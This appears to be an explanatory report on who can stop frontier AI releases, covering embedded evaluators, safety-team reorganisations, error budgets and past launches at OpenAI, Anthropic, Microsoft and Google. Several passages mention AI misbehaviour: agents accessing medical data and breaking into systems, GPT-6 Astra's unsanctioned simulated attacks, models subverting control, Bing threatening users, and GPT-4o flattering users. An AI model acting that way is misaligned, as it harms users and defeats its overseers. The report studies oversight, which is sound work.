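New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 went further, banning the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The amended Act requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.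 The Act has no whistleblower section, so staff must rely on New York's general labour law, which protects employees who report dangers to public health or safety.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI accepted a stronger rule in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments, some of which concern the Safety and Security Committee.

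OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see what its directors see. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

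These terms give named people outside management the power to block a launch. OpenAI made the promises to officials who can go to court, so it can't quietly drop them in the next revision of its Preparedness Framework. The default is still weak, since a model ships unless the committee objects. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the undertakings took effect, so the separation between the two boards depends heavily on Kolter. The committee still has no guarantee of hearing about an override in time.

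### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors stationed in banks. Anthropic was the first to do so, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it began giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. The team's six members work on company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

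A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September.

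| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for a team of six | Its risk assessments, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots, test records and monitoring data from one very large training run | Its own findings, with redactions and possible delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, with redactions |
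| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | One report, on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Some general findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of the five arrangements includes the power to stop a release. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work, which would make it a poor example of outside review, however useful the results.

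Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about such models, so if that model behaved badly, the public would not learn it from Transluce before a release.

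The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can complain to the committee about its access. Under the undertakings to the attorneys general, this committee can halt a release. An evaluator with no veto can therefore give evidence to people who have one, without relying on the chief executive to pass it on. However, Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, not whether a particular model should be released.

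Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, during which its staff will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. They may explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited their work. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition, which covers conversations with employees. If an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that the company dropped an embarrassing test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against gossip, but it also restricts publication of the informal knowledge that is the main reason for putting a reviewer inside a company.

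Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered the title's question with an unqualified no a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties could not audit the company. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has inside the company.

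The last objection is the hardest to answer, and the right to publish answers only part of it. A bank examiner who is refused a document can turn to an agency with legal powers, while an evaluator can only tell the public about the refusal. Even with legal powers, American supervisors who had examiners stationed at JPMorgan in 2012 did not stop its Chief Investment Office from breaking its limits for months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

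### What METR's reviews found

METR had criticised Anthropic's risk reports before any METR staff worked inside the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but later tests of the model persuaded it to agree.

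Access before a release was more limited. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it had ten business days to test the model. Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

A more critical review followed on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the resident team. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling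 out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote this review without resident access, using only Anthropic's internal risk report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Outsiders can evidently find serious faults from documents, provided they get the full versions.

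Outside evaluators had deeper access for two reports published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An internal reviewer who wanted tighter safeguards could cite that judgement, which Anthropic had no power to veto.

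The public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different view.

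Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report, and the company declined on commercial grounds. In his reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) wrote that information withheld from the public need not be withheld from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy within a week. He was relying on Anthropic's goodwill rather than on legal powers like those an FDA inspector can use to see a factory's batch records.

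All these reviews involve judging how dangerous a model is, which is harder than checking whether a company followed its procedures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If experts still disagree about what would count as evidence, redactions do more damage because they keep other researchers from testing and improving the methods.

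### Should someone outside the company decide?

Critics of self-regulation want to take the final decision on releases away from the companies. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) appeared in the newsletter Transformer the day after news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson thought the decision was right but found it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. Cancelling the model was expensive, some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and a rival under the same pressure might release its model. OpenAI had also taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data, which gives reason to doubt it would volunteer bad news about a model. Jackson concluded that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

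Under a licensing rule, the company that built a model could still decide not to release it, and a regulator could also block the release. Drug makers similarly face both the FDA and their own quality units.

It is less clear that governments could do the job well. A shortage of engineers led the FAA to rely on Boeing's own employees. Transformer itself ran an article in April headlined *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. But Jackson cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Government testers can clearly find information relevant to a release decision. In this case, they published their results after OpenAI had released the model, and they had no power to block the release.

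Speed is another difficulty. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and published the system card for GPT-6.2 in mid-November. If approval took most of a year, as it often does for a new drug, companies would be waiting for permission to sell models they had already replaced. Delay can also reduce safety when a new model fixes faults in an old one or helps defenders find security flaws.

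One compromise could follow American merger law, under which companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to block the deal must persuade a court. A similar rule for frontier models would limit the delay and require officials to justify blocking a release. But if the agency lacked the staff to examine a model in time, the model would ship anyway, so the rule would work only if the agency were well funded.

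The court would be most useful as protection against political control. A government that can refuse a release could delay a model from a company that had criticised it, or approve a dangerous one that its armed forces wanted. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such favouritism easier to challenge, though officials could still hide a political motive behind an uncertain test result. The approving agency can also become too close to the companies, as the FAA's managers arguably did over the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

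## Moving safety staff into other teams

American and European regulators do not approve frontier models before release, so the people best placed to object in time work inside the company. Since 2023, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each broken up separate AI ethics or safety teams and moved staff into other groups. The companies often said this would bring safety closer to the people who build the models, which is also the main argument for embedded review. Researchers have interviewed ethics and safety staff about their influence over launches.

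### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but in October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven. A vice-president told the team that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the remaining members as part of 10,000 company-wide job cuts.

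Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules. The company said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in that office and in product teams. Former members of the ethics team told Schiffer and Newton that product teams would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them.

The ethics team had little power even before Microsoft dispersed it, when it was a separate team without a veto. It warned that an image generator planned for the Bing search engine could damage artists' livelihoods, and suggested blocking requests that named living artists. Former staff said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking these requests, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns.

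Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others moved to the AI infrastructure group. A spokesman said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Job cuts had already shrunk the team, and Business Insider had reported that it had little autonomy. The change is consistent with the safety framework Meta published in 2025, under which the teams that build a model help review it.

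### Three teams at OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took charge of alignment research and left for Anthropic three months later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's criticism of the company's priorities. Fortune also reported in May 2024 that the team had never received the promised computing power.

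The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and announced that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's new chief economist and the other members would join various teams. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish and had already given executives and the board much of his advice. He thought no frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, but did not think this view was controversial among OpenAI's leaders.

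Some of Brundage's projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment, which promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. The team lasted about 16 months. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company had moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Achiam left in July.

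None of these three teams had the job of approving releases, so breaking them up did not remove a veto, though it may have weakened OpenAI's long-term research and removed some well-placed critics. Moving work between teams also creates a practical problem, because a project that passed from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment would have needed a third team in less than a year and a half.

### The dispute over Preparedness

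The Preparedness team had a more direct role in release decisions, because it tested models for catastrophic risks before OpenAI released them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject. Senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity.

OpenAI disputes this. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) first relayed the *Financial Times* report, then added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Other articles about the change, such as Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team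 tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, also relied on that report, so they do not independently confirm it.

Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they differ on whether those leaders still form a team. This matters when a danger involves more than one risk, as when a model's hacking ability could help someone steal a weapon design. If the leaders report to Jain, she can combine their findings and take a single objection to the people deciding on a release. If they mainly answer to the teams they work in, each may see only part of the danger.

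Jain's position had changed a few weeks earlier. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 10 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Jain was taking over temporarily. OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research, whose job now included safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

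Even by OpenAI's account, the head of safety reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. If Glaese's researchers help build the models that Jain's staff review, the reviewers are not an independent unit in the sense used here. They are still somewhat separate from the product managers who sell the models. Glaese had also led alignment research, so she may be more sympathetic to an objection than a sales executive would be.

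OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the July reorganisation was a response to the company training models more often and releasing them faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly defended the Preparedness change as a way to integrate safety more closely with model development. Earlier involvement could help, but a faster schedule also leaves reviewers less time to object, whichever team they belong to.

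Preparedness had been unstable long before this dispute. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another research job in July 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare AI. OpenAI said at the time that several teams shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. In February 2026, it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness. Five months later, he moved to a narrower job on AI that improves itself.

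None of the three held the post for a year. HBOS replaced its group risk directors, who were not specialists, almost as often. Even a specialist needs time to learn which test results to distrust and which executives will listen. A company that replaces the person in the post every few months loses some of that knowledge, even if it keeps the team.

OpenAI could still stop work after the reorganisation. It slowed the development of Astra in August and cancelled another release about two months after the reported break-up. The Next Web cited the August decision and offered a favourable interpretation of the new structure, in which analysts work beside the engineers and their warnings do not sit unread in a central office. But the staff who made the August decision possible may equally have learned their methods in the old team. Two decisions are too few to distinguish between these explanations,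 especially as both came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

### What departures can measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He described individuals "giving up" as the company concentrated on products. Losing almost half the safety staff would probably slow their research. The staff numbers don't measure how many dangerous releases the 30 had stopped, or how many the remaining 16 would let through, though journalists often treat such departures as a sign that a company has become less careful.

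People also leave for other reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer as well as several safety leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributed the changes largely to strategy before an expected stock market listing. One unnamed source in the article, who may have had an interest in defending the company, called them an overdue removal of weak leaders. A general turnover of executives is weaker evidence of hostility to safety than departures from the safety teams alone would be.

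David Robinson's resignation is more informative because he worked on the documents behind release decisions. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes an essay he published in *The Atlantic* in October, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He thought AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little time for care. OpenAI replied that it was continually strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's complaint about time is credible because he had seen a dozen launches, but it is still one person's judgement.

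Team names are an unreliable guide to how much power safety staff have. In a survey of organisation charts, a company with a large safety department whose advice nobody follows would look better than a rival with five embedded engineers who must sign off every release. To measure the effect of a reorganisation, a researcher would need a list of proposed releases before and after it, with each reviewer's recommendation, the final decision and any harm that followed. Even then, counting refusals could understate the effect of good embedded engineers, who might have fixed problems before the review.

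### Who could stop a launch

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", people in Silicon Valley companies whose job was to handle ethical problems. They found that three common beliefs worked against these employees: colleagues expected technology to solve the problems technology had caused, trusted talented engineers to judge what was right, and assumed that the market limited what the company could do. An ethics owner who objected to a profitable product on non-technical grounds had to argue against all three.

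Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Most said their companies acted after bad publicity or a customer's complaint, and relied on motivated individuals who got no credit for this work under the usual performance measures. The researchers also held a workshop on what a better arrangement would need. One of its main themes was the ability to veto an AI system, which suggests that many participants did not have it.

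For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked in or around AI ethics and four of whom worked on machine learning without that focus. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and other events. Product teams were mostly friendly, and engineers said they wanted to help. But the company rewarded frequent launches, and teams often didn't act on recommendations that might delay one. The benefits of ethics work were also hard to show in the metrics managers used to judge success. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of duties that are hard to measure.

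Moving the responsibility to product managers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found that product managers who worked with generative AI saw themselves as "guardrails" rather than "gatekeepers", meaning that their role was more to keep a product on course than to decide whether it could pass. Many did not know enough about the underlying models to judge the risks, especially when another company had built them. Some assumed that responsible AI was already taken care of, particularly if their leaders had not stressed that every team shared the duty. The product managers also lacked incentives to give up speed for safety. Embedded review is fragile if the reviewer and the manager each assume that someone else is checking.

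A separate specialist team can also easily become a reason for everyone else to ignore its subject, as the remark in the title of *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) suggests. The paper reports interviews with 25 AI practitioners at a large technology company about the needs of disabled people. Some belonged to a single product's team and others to central teams that served many products. Participants mostly followed their own team's procedures and encountered the company-wide ones around launches and compliance reviews, when products were hardest to change.

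### Persuasion and its costs

The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study had no authority, so they relied on persuasion and diplomacy. They looked for sympathetic engineers, learned how each team worked and tried to present their concerns as improvements to the product. Frequent reorganisations undid this work, because an employee who had spent months gaining a manager's trust might have to start again with a new one. A reviewer with a formal right to refuse approval would also lose some influence in a reorganisation, but would keep that right.

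Ali and colleagues also found that employees who relied on persuasion could damage their careers by raising a problem, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. David Gray Widder and three colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21. Participants' concerns ranged from product faults to military use. Whether they felt able to act depended partly on money and immigration status, because someone whose visa is tied to a job has much more to lose from a dispute. A company that relies on employees to speak up will therefore hear more from those who have less to lose if they are dismissed.

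OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their contacts with outside researchers as part of their work and denied leaking information to the press. Balesni wrote that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The three warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and had not abandoned its safety commitments.

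The public cannot settle that dispute from the two statements. The letter shows a weakness in relying on informal influence, although it does not describe an attempt to block a release. One of the three had worked with the evaluator METR while OpenAI was still writing its rules for contact with outside evaluators, so work that had helped him do his job could later look like misconduct. California's protection for safety staff may not cover conversations with them.

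Employees can spread the risk by acting together. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development. A manager can dismiss one critic much more easily than several hundred. But a petition takes time to organise and usually concerns a general policy, so it is a poor substitute for a reviewer who can refuse a particular model at short notice.

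### How far to trust the interviews

People who agree to be interviewed may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Four of those who took part refused to be recorded. The results may be too negative if frustrated employees were keener to talk, or too positive if the most frightened stayed away.

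Other studies have found similar problems, so the pattern is probably real. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional and routine, but staff often still lacked training and support from their organisations. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, so they had good access to the subject, but their employer also had an interest in it.

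The 161 studies reviewed describe problems much better than they test solutions. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, while only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The studies therefore cannot show whether embedded reviewers stop more bad releases than independent ones.

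Newer research looks at AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM about what made them notice the risks of agents, want to deal with them and feel able to. IBM had an AI ethics board and software for governing its AI, but the researchers did not directly assess how well these covered the new risks. Frontier laboratories are still poorly represented in this research, and most interviewees in the older studies dealt with harms such as unfair treatment or loss of privacy. Disputes over a model that might help someone build a weapon could go better because the stakes are obvious, or worse because the evidence is secret.

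### Microsoft's champions and central office

The best examples of embedding combine it with rules that a product team cannot change alone. At Microsoft, a team building an AI system must write an impact assessment that describes the system's purpose, the people it may affect and the possible harms. Responsible AI "champions" and division leads inside the business help. The team must also report certain uses to the central Office of Responsible AI, including systems that could affect someone's legal status or access to a job or loan, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

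The central office sees cases from the whole company and can apply lessons from one to the next. Microsoft reported that the office had received more than 900 cases by the end of 2023, about 300 of them in that year. These figures show that product teams used the system, but not how many cases ended in a refusal or how many teams failed to report.

In June 2022, under these rules, Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that was supposed to infer people's emotions from their faces, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Its chief responsible AI officer said that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are or how reliably faces reveal them. The feature was a small part of Microsoft's business, so the decision is weak evidence about what would happen to a flagship model. Microsoft also made the decision nine months before it laid off the last of the ethics and society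 team, which suggests that one part of a mixed model can survive while another disappears.

### Google's error budget

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, developed a way to stop releases without having to win an argument each time. Developers want to release new features, but each change can break something, and the reliability engineers deal with the failures. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, explains how the two groups agree in advance on an acceptable amount of failure, which they call the error budget.

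Suppose a service receives 10 million requests every 28 days and has a target of answering 99.9% of them correctly. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 10,000 failed requests. Monitoring software counts the failures over the latest 28 days. Suppose also that two faulty releases cause all of these failures.

| Day | What happens | Failures in the latest 28 days | New releases |
|---|---|---|---|
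| 3 | A faulty release causes 6,000 failures | 6,000 | Allowed |
| 12 | A second faulty release causes 5,000 failures | 11,000 | Frozen |
| 31 | The failures from day 3 drop out of the count | 5,000 | Allowed again |

The freeze lasts from day 12 to day 30. A sample policy that Google engineers published in 2018 exempts fixes for security problems and the most urgent faults, and sends disagreements to the chief technology officer. A product manager can ask for an override, but has to persuade someone outside the team. Developers have a reason to test their work carefully, because a faulty release uses up the budget for the next one. If they have plenty of budget left, the reliability engineers have no reason to delay their releases.

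The example of Google's reliability engineers is strong evidence that people who work closely with developers can have real power over releases, but it gives weaker support to ordinary embedded review. These engineers generally report to their own managers, not to the heads of the products they support. They can also hand an unreliable service back to its developers, who then have to answer the alarms at night themselves. An embedded safety engineer whose pay and priorities depend on the product lead has neither protection.

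AI companies could use a similar rule for harms that are frequent, small and easy to count. For example, a company could freeze updates to a chatbot whenever more than an agreed share of sampled conversations contained dangerous medical advice. The rule would do little about catastrophes, where even one failure is unacceptable, and it could not be applied to a new model that has no record in use. Companies could partly address these problems by counting warning signs during testing and internal use, such as a model's attempts to leave its test environment, and setting the limit at or near zero.

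Lowering the target also weakens the rule. In the example, changing it from 99.9% to 99.8% would double the budget to 20,000 failures and end the freeze on day 12, without making the service more reliable. A new risk model eased the constraint on JPMorgan's traders in the same way.

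## AI releases that went ahead and releases that were stopped

Google's engineers agree on an error budget before anything breaks. AI companies have seldom had such a rule for when a product was ready but somebody doubted that it was safe. In four cases between 2022 and 2025, a company went ahead although its reviewers had doubts, had too little time, or had never seen the product. From July 2025 to November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed, restricted or cancelled several releases. Nobody has publicly shown that a reviewer refused a release and the company had to obey, so these later cases don't establish that reviewers had gained veto power.

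### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major new models before the public used them. Late that year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on a small number of Bing users in India without asking the board first, so the board had no chance to object.

The story came out a year and a half later, in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had run the test in India without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

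OpenAI's directors did not know about the test either. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that they learned of it when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting, at which nobody had mentioned it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified about the test in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She did not think this model had posed a great danger, but she wanted companies to get used to following their safety procedures before more powerful models arrived.

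Microsoft hurried to launch the new Bing in February 2023 because it hoped to take search traffic from Google. Within days, the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love for a reporter. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions. An earlier review might have caught the problem, though reviewers could also have missed it.

A veto can't stop a product that nobody submits for review. The joint board apparently had no way to detect an undeclared test and no penalty for one.

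### Bard and the rewritten risk assessment

In March 2023, two members of Google's responsible AI team wrote an assessment of Bard, the company's competitor to ChatGPT, that recommended against releasing it. *The New York Times* reported that their manager, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks.

Gennai disputed this account. She told the newspaper that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks the reviewers had left out. Google said a group of senior leaders had then approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and warnings.

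Some evidence supported the reviewers. Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before the launch found that it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. One called it a "pathological liar". In a February message seen by thousands of colleagues, another asked them not to launch it.

Google was under unusual pressure that spring. ChatGPT had become very popular, Microsoft had added a chatbot to Bing, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March and to most of the world in May. Bard kept making mistakes, but there were no public reports of a disaster on the scale the reviewers had feared.

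The two reviewers worked in a specialist team outside the product group, which suggests that separation alone is not enough. Their manager controlled the document that senior leaders would read. If the reviewers could have attached their original finding, the leaders might still have approved the launch, but they would have known that they were overriding the reviewers.

### GPT-4o, twice

OpenAI gave its testers very little time before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, though it did not overrule them. The *Washington Post* reported that safety staff had about a week to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, and that the company sent invitations to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May, a day before Google's annual developer conference.

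One employee told the newspaper that they had "basically failed at the process". A member of the Preparedness team agreed that the schedule had been squeezed but thought the tests were sufficient, and OpenAI said it had not cut corners. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. The system card OpenAI published that August rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which the company's framework allowed release.

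The GPT-4o release may have been within the rules, and there is no public record of anyone formally refusing to approve it. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

In the second episode, OpenAI released an update to the same model on 25 April 2025, even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and the testers did not call the problem sycophancy.

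Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release. It later wrote that trusting the user data over the testers had been "the wrong call". One cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery.

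The testers had no metrics to support their point, while the people in favour of the launch had several. OpenAI tried to correct this imbalance when it changed its launch process in May 2025. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (confidently making things up), even if the evidence was qualitative and the user data looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers, more hands-on testing, and a test for sycophancy. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement who could block a launch or whether an executive could overrule that person.

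### A delay before releasing weights

On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years, which the company had already delayed once and was due to release the following week. He wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and retrain it. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his reason for caution: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

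Unlike the sycophantic update, which OpenAI withdrew within a few days, this model could not be withdrawn after release, so delaying it made sense even if nobody had found a particular fault. No reviewer publicly claimed to have asked for the delay. Aidan Clark, the vice-president of research who led the project, wrote that the company wanted a model it was proud of "along every axis", which suggests that safety may not have been the only concern. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model the same day, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to improve its own.

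OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August. Before the release, OpenAI staff had retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to imitate what a capable attacker might do. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" danger threshold. The group's recorded role was to support a release, and it is unclear whether it contributed to the delay.

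### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and offered them up to 100 million dollars in free use. Anthropic announced the restriction as its own decision, and the public would not necessarily know if a reviewer had asked for it.

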